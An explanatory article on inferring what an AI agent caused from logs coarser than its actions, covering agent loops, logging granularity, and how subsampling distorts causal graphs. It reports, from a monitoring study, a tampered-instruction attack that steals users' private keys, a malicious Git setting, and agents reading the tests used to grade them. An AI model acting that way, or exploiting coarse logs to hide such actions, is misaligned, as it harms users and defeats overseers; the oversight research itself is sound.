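# Inferring what an AI agent caused when its actions are recorded more coarsely than it acts

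## What an overseer records and what it wants to know

An AI agent is a computer program that gives a language model a task, carries out the actions the model outputs, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and passes back the results. An overseer is the person or program that has to check what the agent did. The overseer rarely sees everything, so it tries to work out what the agent caused from a record, which may be a log, a summary or an hourly copy of the files. Each entry in the record often covers many actions.

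Economists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because they had monthly or quarterly figures for processes that change faster than that. *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) quotes a warning from 1984 that "causality is defined for the true processes", and not for an equation that fits the subsampled data.

### The agent loop

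*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

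Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, and other code executes it. An overseer could record every action at this handoff, which makes the tool call a natural unit of the agent's behaviour. This unit is sometimes too coarse, since one call can launch a script that changes fifty files. Here, a *step* means one action at the finest level needed to answer the question, usually a tool call but sometimes a single file write.

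OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "turn" differently. In OpenAI's usage, as Bolin describes it, a turn is everything between the user's message and the final answer, and it can include hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a turn is one round trip between model and tools. A log with one entry per turn is therefore fairly detailed under Anthropic's definition and extremely coarse under OpenAI's. Even Anthropic's smaller unit can combine events that an overseer may want to see separately. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent repairs some failing tests in four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth. A one-line entry for the third turn would combine a cause, the edit, with its effect, the passing tests.

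How much of this the overseer sees depends partly on settings. Developers who build on Anthropic's agent software can receive only the final result, a message for each model response, or a live stream. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, also writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Their criteria for a useful log distinguish an operation's inputs and results from its timestamp and status, and a log can contain many timestamps and statuses without showing what the agent read.

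### One agent, three poor records

Suppose an agent works for a purchasing department. It reads a web page (X), writes a line to its notes (Y) and sends a message (Z), then starts again with another page. A complete record of one round might look like this:

```
step 1  14:02:07  read_page     supplier price list
step 2  14:02:11  write_note    "Part 40 up 30 percent"
step 3  14:02:16  send_message  "Hold the order for part 40"
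```

Assume for simplicity that the agent writes each message from its notes alone. The page then influences the note, the note influences the message, and the page reaches the message only by way of the note: X → Y → Z. These arrows make up the *true graph*, the causes and effects at the *action timescale*, which is the pace at which one step can influence the next. Here that is about five seconds. (In an agent like Codex the text of the page would still be in the prompt when the model composed the message, so a direct arrow from X to Z would probably belong in the graph as well.)

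An overseer can lose detail by *subsampling*, which means keeping every k-th step and dropping the rest. The number k is the sampling factor. With k = 3, the round above leaves a single line:

```
step 3  14:02:16  send_message  "Hold the order for part 40"
```

Because the agent's routine also has three steps, every later line will be a message too. Anyone reading this log would conclude that the agent only sends messages.

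*Batching* merges k steps into one entry, by a sum, an average, a written summary or a shared timestamp:

```
14:02  3 actions  checked prices, updated notes, messaged purchasing
```

All the actions are there, but they have one time between them, and the order of the words is the only hint about the order of events. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot of the state of the work, without the steps that led to it:

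```
15:00  snapshot  notes file: 20 lines; outbox: 20 messages
```

The notes and the messages survive in the snapshot. The price list does not, because reading a page changes no file.

Gong and colleagues distinguish the first two schemes for numerical data, where batching means averaging k consecutive observations. Checkpoints come from computing practice, and their nearest statistical equivalent is subsampling the state of the files instead of the actions. The first two schemes also match their statistical versions only loosely. A subsampled series in the statistical papers has a value for every variable at each moment it keeps, which the one-line log above lacks. A batch in numerical data is an average, which is much easier to reason about than a prose summary.

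### What usually drives the agent, and what caused this

Suppose the purchasing department held the order and lost a week as a result. The overseer might ask what generally influences the agent's messages, such as whether the pages it reads affect what it sends over thousands of rounds. Or it might ask why the agent sent this particular message at 14:02:16.

Philosophers distinguish type causation, which relates kinds of events, from token causation, which relates particular events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives "general" causation as another name for the first, and "singular" or "actual" causation for the second. *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) contrasts "smoking causes cancer" with "Alice's smoking caused her cancer". Regularities across many cases support the first claim, while the second depends on what would have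 happened to Alice had she not smoked. For an agent, *attribution* means naming the particular step, model call or agent that brought about a particular outcome.

A correct answer to the general question can be wrong about a single case. Pages may shape most of the agent's messages, but this one may have come from a standing instruction to hold any order above a certain value, in which case the agent would have sent it whatever the price list contained. Averages can also hide dependence. If half the pages push the agent towards holding an order and half towards placing one, the average effect of reading a page may be zero even though every message depended on a page. Delbianco and colleagues write the effect in one case as Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the cause present minus the outcome with it absent. They make the stronger argument that once outcomes vary without bound, the average no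 longer represents any actual individual.

Y(1) − Y(0) cannot be observed directly because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Alice cannot live her life again as a non-smoker, so the evidence about her has to come from other people. Agents are easier to study, since an overseer with a sufficiently detailed record can go back to a step, change it and run the rest again. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a system that does this with failed runs, and it turned a substantial fraction of them into successes. A rerun may still not show exactly what would have happened in the original run, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently the second time. The overseer also has to know which step to change, and cannot tell that from a line reading "3 actions".

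*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation "has been elusive", and some researchers have stopped looking for one. An overseer who wants to know which step was to blame first has to decide whether a step counts only if the outcome would not have happened without it, or whether contributing to the outcome is enough.

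### Graphs, interventions and hidden causes

Work on the general question usually starts from a causal graph over time. It has a node for each variable at each step and an arrow wherever one influences another, for example from the page at step t−1 to the note at step t. When the same arrows repeat throughout, it is convenient to fold the graph so that each variable appears once. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) call the result a summary graph in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series. Folding discards the delays and can create loops. If the agent's notes lead it to open further pages, the folded graph has arrows from pages to notes and from notes back to pages, although no event has caused itself.

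Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, draw two such graphs for any process, the true graph at the timescale of the system and the *measured graph* at the timescale of the measurements. The measured graph contains the arrows that a correct analysis of the coarse record would show. The two graphs can differ even when the analyst makes no mistake and has unlimited data.

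The usual meaning of an arrow today comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its normal causes. X causes Y if setting X differently would change Y or the probabilities of its values. In the example, the overseer could swap the price list for one with last month's prices and see whether the note changes. The intervention only has to be possible in principle, so the definition also covers systems that nobody can experiment on.

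Suppose the user tells the agent, through an unlogged channel, to stop buying from the supplier. The agent records the instruction in a note, and one step later it messages purchasing because of the instruction, not the note. The instruction is a *hidden common cause* of the note and the message. In the record, notes of this kind reliably come just before messages of this kind, yet deleting the note would not have stopped the message. When a hidden cause links two variables at the same recorded moment, the graph has a two-headed arrow between them, Y ↔ Z. Many methods assume there are no hidden common causes. This assumption is called causal sufficiency, and Butler and colleagues describe it as entirely untestable. It is especially hard to defend when records are coarse, because any missing step may have influenced several recorded steps.

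### Granger causality and the vector autoregression

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger popularised a way of looking for causes without intervening. The idea has roots in the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* explains it with national income: past GDP predicts this quarter's GDP imperfectly, and a second series "Granger-causes" GDP if adding its past values improves the prediction. In the fuller definition, the second series must still improve the prediction when the forecaster already uses every other available series. The test compares a model fitted without the second series' past values to one fitted with them, and checks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would allow.

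This definition is based on prediction, and it can disagree with Pearl's. In the case of the unlogged instruction, the notes would Granger-cause the messages because they help predict them. Butler and colleagues explain that different mechanisms can generate exactly the same probabilities, so predictive success alone cannot show what an intervention would do. The two definitions agree under certain conditions, and much of the theory is about specifying those conditions.

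The standard model for the test is the *vector autoregression*, which needs numbers. Let the overseer score the latest page, the latest note and the latest message after every step, according to how strongly each speaks against placing the order. Write x_t for the list of scores after step t. The model is

```
x_t = A x_{t-1} + e_t
```

where A is a table of influences and e_t is noise, whatever enters afresh at step t, independent from one series to another and from one step to the next. To keep the table small, take only the message (first row and column) and the note (second row and column), with numbers that Gong and colleagues use:

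```
A =  [ 0.8   0.5 ]
     [ 0    -0.8 ]
```

The 0.5 in the message's row and the note's column means that if the note's score is one unit higher now, and everything else is the same, the message's score will be half a unit higher one step later. The 0 beneath the 0.8 means that the message has no influence on the next note. The 0.8 and −0.8 describe how each series carries over into its own next value. In a model like this, with no hidden common causes, the note Granger-causes the message if the true value in the 0.5's position is not zero, and otherwise it does not. Gong and colleagues picked these numbers because the 0.5 becomes 0 when only every second step is recorded.

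No agent fits this equation exactly. The equation applies the same A at every step, whereas the agent in the example alternates between reading, writing and sending. It also assumes that each step depends directly only on the one before, as do the graphs Hyttinen and colleagues use. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, so a page from forty steps ago can directly affect the current step. An analyst can include more past steps in the model, or treat the entire prompt as part of the agent's current state, but then there is far more to estimate. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, which may change how the past affects the present. Agents do suit the theory in one respect, because their actions come in countable steps, whereas someone studying a brain or a climate has to choose how to divide continuous time.

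### How far the theory has reached AI agents

Much of this theory comes from econometrics, neuroscience and climate science, to which Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, trace Granger causality and its relatives. They also point out that there is generally no guarantee that recording times match the times of the underlying events. The applications in *One Thing Leads to Another* range from Moroccan wheat yields to intensive-care patients. Its short part on AI is about building better models, for instance by choosing which inputs a prediction model should rely on, and does not discuss overseeing agents.

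Researchers have only recently applied these methods to agents, and they do not yet use terms consistently. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) monitor groups of language-model agents for attacks that spread from one agent to another. After every turn, they estimate how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. Their measure is a form of transfer entropy, which replaces Granger's prediction error with information-theoretic uncertainty. They define causal influence as predictive information of this kind. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls its method "Granger-style", but it blocks the messages from one agent to another and reruns the whole system to see whether the task score drops. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and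 it supports a stronger conclusion than prediction does. An overseer should therefore find out which of these procedures a monitoring tool used when it labels a result "causal".

Neither work tests how its conclusions change as the record gets coarser, and no study seems to have measured how an overseer's errors about an AI agent grow with k. A theorem about linear series shows that a record of every second step can erase a real influence. Inferring that the same will happen with a purchasing agent is reasonable only to the extent that the agent behaves like such a series.

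## Measuring the gap between the agent's pace and the record

To use theorems about records that keep only every kth step, an overseer must know k, the number of steps the agent takes per entry. The value of k depends on what counts as a step. If a log has one line per tool call, k is 1 for questions about tool calls, but it might be 2 or 50 for questions about which files the agent opened.

### Counting events layer by layer

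An agent acts at several layers at once, and the overseer needs a separate k for each:

1. Model calls: one prompt and the reply to it.
2. Tool calls: the actions that a reply requests.
3. Commands inside a script: one tool call launches a script, which starts other programs.
4. System calls: a running program asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file or connect to another computer.
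5. Later effects: something the agent left behind, such as a scheduled job or a changed setting, takes effect after the run.

An overseer can estimate k by putting the agent under a monitor more detailed than the record for a few typical runs, counting the events at each layer, and dividing each count by the number of entries in the record for those runs. The extra monitor is needed because a log with one line per script doesn't show how many commands the script ran. The overseer then assumes that the ratios hold roughly once the monitor is off.

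It helps to note beside each k whether the record is subsampled or batched, because subsampling and batching distort causal conclusions differently even when k is the same.

### One run, counted

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, describe a monitor detailed enough for such a count. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records, from outside the agent, the system calls and network traffic of the agent and of every program it starts. In their running example, Codex uses the model glm-5.3-flash to find the invented references in a bibliography. Codex's own log of one such run has 15 entries, each with a thought, an action and a result. Adding up the monitor's counts for that run gives the following, with the last column showing k for an overseer who keeps only a one-line summary:

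| Layer | Events | k for Codex's log (15 entries) | k for a one-line summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that Codex logged | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Commands started | 109 | 7.3 | 109 |
| File accesses | 30 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Network connections | 261 | 17.4 | 261 |

If each of the 15 entries came from a single model reply, k for model calls is 1 as well.

The value of k depends heavily on the unit chosen. In one entry, the agent's code looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, and made 35 connections to do it, so k is 7 if a step is a lookup and 35 if a step is a connection. Lookups are the better unit for asking whether Crossref's answers affected the verdict. Connections are better for investigating a data leak, since any one of them could have carried data out. Even the count of 261 is incomplete, because AgentSpy leaves out very frequent system calls that name no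 file, host or program.

Even when k is small, the log can miss the event that matters most. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a tampered set of instructions that tells the agent to run a script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check that the task expects. The agent's log contains one tool call, which finished successfully. It omits the few system calls that made up the theft, including those in which a program opened the key file and connected to the server.

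Records of outcomes alone are coarser still. The researchers took 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test, so an overseer who kept only the test results could not have told them apart. Two of the researchers inspected AgentSpy's reports on these combinations by hand. They flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task, including 6 in which the agent read the tests used to grade it. They flagged 15 because the agent reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task.

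Later effects are hard to count, as the same paper's security experiment shows. The researchers planted five kinds of malicious script, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of those attacks. The four they missed came from a script that added a malicious destination to the settings of Git, the software that tracks versions of code. The setting does harm only when somebody later sends code to that destination, and nobody did so during those runs. The overseer therefore cannot yet compute k for this layer when a run ends. A list of the settings, scheduled jobs and scripts that the agent changed at least shows where to keep recording.

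This kind of monitoring seems to have low enough overhead for occasional calibration. In 12 comparisons of runs with and without the monitor, the researchers found no significant difference in running time, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only large slowdowns.

### Where the coarseness comes from

Some of the gap is deliberate. To save storage, monitoring software may keep only a sample of what happens. A setting of 10 percent could mean that it keeps one run in ten complete, or that it keeps one entry in ten from every run. The first leaves k at 1 but gives the overseer fewer runs to learn from, while the second makes k = 10. Anyone who inherits a sampled log should find out which one the setting means.

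Summaries are another source of this gap. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action took place, and that the system that acted may also have written the explanation. They audited 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, chosen for their technical detail. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 6 made clear where a person or a policy could stop the agent before an action. The audit covers what outsiders can read about these systems, and companies may have records they do not describe publicly.

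Logs can also be coarse because models now request several tools at once. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude may by default call several tools in a single response, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls. Anthropic lets the developer run the calls one after another or all at once, then return the results together in one message. A log with one entry per message therefore merges the calls, and may not list them in the order they ran. (Anthropic's tools for operating a browser or a desktop are an exception, since the developer has to run those calls in the listed order.) Anthropic's documentation also includes a few lines of code that compute k for such a log, which is the average number of tool calls per message among messages with at least one.

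In a group of parallel calls, the result of one call cannot have prompted the request for another, because the model requested them all before it received any results. The calls can still affect each other, for instance through a shared file. Anthropic gives advice for batches in which calls seem to depend on each other, which suggests that developers run into this.

Anthropic has also published an example of a "batch tool", a tool that invokes several others. A log that lists only the names of the tools the model called would have one entry for the whole group.

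The gap widens when the model writes a script that makes its tool calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking the spending of 20 employees against their budgets. If the model calls the tool directly, this takes 20 round trips. With programmatic tool calling, one script makes all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who overspent. The individual results never enter the model's prompt, so a log built from the prompt has one entry for 20 lookups.

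The developer's own program can keep a finer record, because the script pauses at every call to one of the developer's tools until the program supplies the result. An overseer who stores these requests has k = 1 for the lookups and can tell which script made each one from a field named `caller`. The causal graph is also simpler. The model receives only the script's final output, so one employee's figures can affect its next decision only through that output.

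OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same arrangement, with programs in JavaScript and a similar field for linking calls. AI SDK's *Code Mode* offers an experimental version in another developer framework. OpenAI recommends direct calls for writing data and for actions that need approval. A developer who follows this advice will record the agent's changes in more detail than its reads, which an overseer would probably want.

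Programs of this sort are easier to follow than ordinary shell scripts. OpenAI's generated programs can reach outside systems only through tools the developer has enabled. A shell script can start other programs and open connections without further tool calls, leaving only a single "execute script" line in the framework's log, as happened with the stolen keys.

Developers can save money by letting models work this way. On a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, Anthropic measured roughly 38 percent fewer billed input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) with no loss of accuracy. On customer-service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, the feature raised costs by about 8 percent. Logs are therefore likely to become coarser first in bulk work.

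### What agent logs tend to leave out

A record can have k = 1 at every layer and still lack the information that would connect one step to the next. Wang and colleagues, whose survey appeared in November 2026, provide a checklist for this. Of their 90 studies, 16 are about producing logs, and they compare these by ten criteria:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where does logging take place? | Whole runs; individual model and tool calls; messages and handoffs between agents or components |
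| What does an entry contain? | Context, such as which agent acted and in what state; inputs and results; times, costs and other quantities; stated reasoning; permissions |
| How does the log capture it? | Code built into the agent's software; interception at an outer boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system |

The sixteen approaches generally cover local operations well, and commonly record individual calls with their inputs and results. They cover interactions between agents and components less consistently. Wang and colleagues explain that this is hard to repair because a record of what happened at each end of an exchange does not show how the two ends were connected. This is a serious gap for causal questions. If one agent's log records that it finished a price check, and another's records that it cancelled an order a second later, the overseer needs a record of the handoff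 between them to know whether the price check led to the cancellation.

Fewer approaches record reasoning and permissions. Software can observe an operation directly, but the agent has to state its reasoning, and somebody has to attach the relevant permission to the action. If the log omits them, analysts can only guess at them later. One system in the survey, Watson, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but this reconstruction is an inference and should not be recorded as something the agent produced. A permission missing from the log can also be a hidden common cause, like the unlogged instruction to the purchasing agent.

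Most approaches build logging into the agent's software, where the logging can access the agent's context but only if the software exposes it. A smaller group, including AgentSight, monitors the agent from outside and can record what scripts do, but someone must then work out which of the agent's decisions led to each event. Only a few approaches combine the two.

None of the survey's ten criteria covers the rate of recording. The survey marks whether an approach captures individual calls, so an approach that captures one call in fifty could get the same mark as one that captures every call. An overseer choosing a logging tool should therefore check k as well.

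### How much of the record people read

An overseer's conclusions depend on which parts of the log somebody reads. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents in real time, and most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning as it worked. The form of oversight they discussed most was reviewing the work after it was finished. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers split their work into small tasks, which agents completed quickly.

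As a shortcut, several developers used the agent's plan instead of the record, treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. A plan precedes the agent's steps, so it cannot contain evidence that a step departed from it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, provide more recent and broader evidence, from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. In the survey, 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The percentages suggest that this was 43 of the 107 people who received the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Just over half (52.3 percent) check the result at the end, while 30.8 percent review changes step by step and 26.2 percent watch which files the agent reads.

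Earlier in the survey, 67.0 percent of all 115 respondents said they check reasoning traces, logs or trajectories. But 42.1 percent of those asked the later questions said they sometimes read less of the reasoning, or skip it, because of time, fatigue or too much information. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they check. In one of the franker interviews, a developer with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading any of it.

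So there is a second k to calculate, based only on the entries that somebody reads. In the bibliography run, Codex's log has k = 1 for logged actions, but k is 15 for a reviewer who opens only the answer file. If something goes wrong, the overseer can go back to the unread entries, but can't recover a step that was never recorded.

### k changes within a run

Most theory about coarse records treats k as a constant, as when a record keeps every second step or averages every ten, but k was not constant in the bibliography run. The entry with the Crossref lookups covers 35 network connections. A later entry, for a script that searches Google Scholar, covers none, because the script stopped when it could not find a component it needed. The average of 17.4 connections per entry is far from both.

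The value of k also does not carry over reliably from one run to the next. Bühler and colleagues ran the bibliography task three times with the same model, and the agent started 32, 57 and 109 commands. All three runs passed the tests. The ratios from a calibration run are therefore rough guides, and one run is not enough to set them.

Records made at fixed time intervals have a further problem, since agents work at different speeds. Across the tasks in the same study, the agent's median running time was 103 seconds with the fastest model and 413 seconds with the slowest. Snapshots taken every minute would record a typical run once or twice with the fastest model and six or seven times with the slowest. Hourly snapshots would usually show only the state left after the run ended.

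The variation is also systematic. A model that can write programs chooses, within the limits the developer sets, whether to make twenty calls one at a time or put them in one script. The developer documentation recommends scripts for repetitive work on many items, so one entry is likely to cover the most events when the agent is doing the most. An agent might also switch to a script because direct calls have failed, in which case the events under study have changed the rate of recording. A method that assumes a fixed k cannot account for this.

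An overseer can partly address this by counting the events for each entry and reporting the minimum, median and maximum. For calls from generated code, the `caller` field makes the count easy. The overseer can then apply a result that assumes k = 2 to the stretches of a run where k stays close to 2. To explain a single outcome, such as why the agent put off an order, the overseer needs k for the entries just before it, which may be very different from the average over the whole run.

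## What recording only every k-th step does to apparent causes

Suppose an overseer scores the purchasing agent's latest page, note and message after every step, but keeps only every k-th set of scores. Even if k never changes, the record is infinitely long and the overseer analyses it without error, the conclusions about what caused what can still be wrong. Which ones are wrong depends on k and on the shape of the true causal graph.

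Granger's *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969) described one of these errors. If one series influences another a time unit later, and the data cover only every second unit, the influence can seem instantaneous. Granger suggested that much of the apparent "instantaneous causality" in economics would disappear with more frequent recording. He also warned that long gaps between observations can make a one-way influence look like a two-way one. Econometricians worked on the problem for decades. Gong and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Massimiliano Marcellino, who found that coarser recording preserves a couple of long-run properties of time series but not causality.

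Most of this work was about equations. Danks and Plis (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series*, studied how undersampling changes the causal graph. The change is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two rules about paths

Hyttinen and colleagues state the answer as two rules:

1. The measured graph has an arrow i → j exactly when the true graph has a path of length k from i to j.
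2. The measured graph has a two-headed arrow i ↔ j exactly when some variable reaches both i and j by paths of the same length, and that length is less than k.

The length of a path is the number of arrows in it, and a path may pass through the same variable more than once. Each arrow takes one step, so an influence from one recorded moment to the next must travel along exactly k arrows. The second rule covers influences that start between recorded moments. If the common cause acted fewer than k steps ago, it acted after the previous entry, so its effects on i and j appear together in the record but the cause does not.

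The rules are theorems that hold whether the variables are numbers or categories and whether their relationships are linear or nonlinear. They require that each step depend directly only on the step before, that every influence take at least one step, and that the true graph have no hidden common causes. Hyttinen and colleagues also assume that effects along different paths never cancel exactly.

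### Page, note and message

In the purchasing example, the true graph is X → Y → Z, where X is the page, Y is the note and Z is the message. Under the rules, the measured graph depends on whether each variable also influences its own next value. The table omits arrows from a variable to itself.

| Recording | Without self-influence | With self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (k = 1) | X → Y, Y → Z | X → Y, Y → Z |
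| Every second step (k = 2) | X → Z | X → Y, Y → Z, X → Z, X ↔ Y, Y ↔ Z |
| Every third step (k = 3) | no arrows | X → Y, Y → Z, X → Z, X ↔ Y, Y ↔ Z, X ↔ Z |

Without self-influence, the only path of length 2 runs from X to Z, so at k = 2 both true arrows vanish and a new one appears from X to Z. Two-headed arrows don't appear, because they require paths of equal length, and X reaches Y in one step but Z in two. At k = 3 no path is long enough to produce a one-way arrow either, so the agent's pages, notes and messages would look unrelated. Danks and Plis proved more generally that if the true graph has no loops or self-influence, no one-way arrows remain once k exceeds the length of its longest path.

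We can infer little about the agent from an empty graph like this, because it could come from the chain X → Y → Z, from the same three variables in another order, or from variables that are unrelated. Programs that work backwards from the record therefore return a set of possible true graphs. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program.

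Self-influence is more realistic for this agent, since the score of the latest note stays the same until the agent writes another. A path can then stay at one variable for a step. X → Y remains at k = 2 because an influence can go from X to Y in one step and stay at Y for the next, and Y → Z remains for the same reason. X → Z also appears, because the two-step path from page to note to message is still there. The unrecorded page in between affects both the next recorded page and the next recorded note, which produces the two-headed arrow X ↔ Y.

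An ordinary analysis will find the extra arrow X → Z and show no sign that anything is wrong. In the full record, once an overseer knows the note from one step ago, the page adds no information about the message. When every second step is missing, the overseer has only the note from two steps ago. The page from two steps ago helps predict the missing note, so it also helps predict the message. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Boeken and Mooij, 2026) describes the same danger for systems that change continuously and have no smallest step. It treats data recorded at intervals as a projection of the continuous process, in which independences between variables may disappear.

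### Blocking the wrong thing

Suppose the overseer no longer trusts the supplier's web pages and wants to stop them from affecting what the agent sends. In the true graph, controlling the notes is enough, for instance by having a person write or approve each one, because the pages affect the messages only through the notes.

The measured graph at k = 2, with self-influence, shows a route from X to Z that bypasses Y. An overseer who assumes this route is real will conclude that the pages need blocking as well as the notes. Hyttinen and colleagues make this point with a three-variable example in which the analyst prepares two interventions when one would do. Blocking the pages could hamper an agent whose job is to read them.

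Without self-influence, the record at k = 2 is misleading in a different way, because it shows the page affecting the message and the note affecting nothing. Blocking the pages would stop their influence, but the overseer would have no reason to guard the notes, even though anyone who could tamper with the notes file would control the messages.

The first rule implies that, under its assumptions, every one-way arrow in the measured graph corresponds to some path in the true graph. The page does affect the message, even if only through the note. The overseer can therefore read such an arrow as "influences, directly or indirectly", but should not conclude anything from a missing arrow.

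### Loops

Agents usually work in loops. Suppose an agent's message (X) affects the reply it gets (Y), the reply determines which page it reads next (Z), and the page affects its next message. The true graph is then X → Y → Z → X. *A Constraint Optimization Approach to Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2017) uses this graph as its opening example. If no variable directly influences itself, recording every second step gives X → Z, Z → Y and Y → X, so every arrow appears reversed.

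An overseer who wanted to change the notes would then try to change the messages, even though the page determines the note directly. If the overseer set both the page and the message by hand, the measured graph would predict that the note depends on the message and not on the page, when the reverse is true.

At k = 3, each variable seems to influence only itself. At k = 4 the correct graph returns, and after that the pattern repeats. A coarser record can therefore give a more accurate graph than a finer one, but an overseer who doesn't know the true graph can't tell which values of k will recover it.

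Danks and Plis found that this cycling stops if, within each group of variables that all influence one another, the loop lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. A group meets this condition if one of its variables influences itself, because self-influence is a loop of length 1. But the graph then settles into a form with no useful detail, in which every variable in a group seems to influence every other and a two-headed arrow joins every pair.

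Danks and Plis proved that this happens by k = 2(n − 1) at the latest for a group of n variables, at least one of which influences itself. The purchasing agent has three variables, so if its notes persist from one step to the next, the limit is k = 4. Checking the paths confirms that all the arrows are present at k = 4 and that one is still missing at k = 3. An overseer who keeps only every fourth step would learn that pages, notes and messages are causally connected, but not how.

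This is probably the most important result for agents, whose prompts supply both the loops and the memory. Nobody seems to have tested how well the theorem describes real agents, but sampling factors of 4 or more are easy to reach.

### How strong the apparent influence is

The path rules show which arrows appear but not how strong they are. The vector autoregression x_t = A x_{t-1} + e_t can answer that. If the record lacks step t−1, the equation for that step can replace it:

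```
x_t = A x_{t-1} + e_t
    = A (A x_{t-2} + e_{t-1}) + e_t
    = A² x_{t-2} + (e_t + A e_{t-1})
```

For a general k, the same substitution multiplies the previous recorded scores by A^k and collects the noise from k steps in the bracket. That noise is unrelated to the previous entry, so it does not bias the regression. If we regress each entry on the one before, the estimate therefore converges to A^k, not A, as the record grows, which is Theorem 1 of Gong and colleagues.

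This agrees with the path rules. Each number in A^k is a sum over the paths of length k between two variables, where each path contributes the product of the numbers on its arrows. The sum is zero if there is no such path, or if there are several and their contributions cancel.

The table of influences introduced earlier, from Gong and colleagues, is such a case. The message comes first and the note second:

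```
A  = [ 0.8   0.5 ]        A² = [ 0.64   0    ]
     [ 0    -0.8 ]             [ 0      0.64 ]
```

The top right number in A² is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The two terms are the two routes from a note to the message two steps later. The note affects the next message score, which carries over to the following step, and this contributes +0.4. The note also affects the next note, which then affects the message. This contributes −0.4 because each note in this example tends to lean the opposite way from the last. The two contributions cancel, so past notes don't help predict the message in a record of every second step, and a Granger test detects no influence.

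The influence does leave a trace in the noise. If each noise term has variance 1, the noise in the coarse record has these variances and covariances:

```
[  1.89  -0.4  ]
[ -0.4    1.64 ]
```

The −0.4 is a link between the note and the message at the same recorded moment, with a correlation of about −0.23. It comes from the note's noise at the missing step, which affects both. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, work out these figures and call the result "the opposite of the true data generating model". (Their text misprints the −0.8 in A as −0.5, but the results are the ones for −0.8.) In the true model, a higher note score raises the message score after a delay, and there is no link within a moment. The record shows no delayed influence, but it does show a link within a moment, and this has the wrong sign because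 the unexplained parts of the two scores tend to move in opposite directions.

Changing the −0.8 in the example to +0.8, so that a note tends to lean the same way as the last one, gives a very different error. The next table shows the note's apparent influence on the message with each value.

| k | Note carries over at −0.8 | Note carries over at +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
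| 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.14 |

With −0.8, the influence appears in the record only when k is odd, because the effects of a note cancel when k is even. With +0.8, the effects accumulate over the unrecorded steps, so an overseer who took the figure for k = 4 as the effect of one step would overestimate it by a factor of two. In both columns, the influence eventually fades as k grows. Gong and colleagues point out that this happens in any stable system, and that estimates from a limited record then have large errors.

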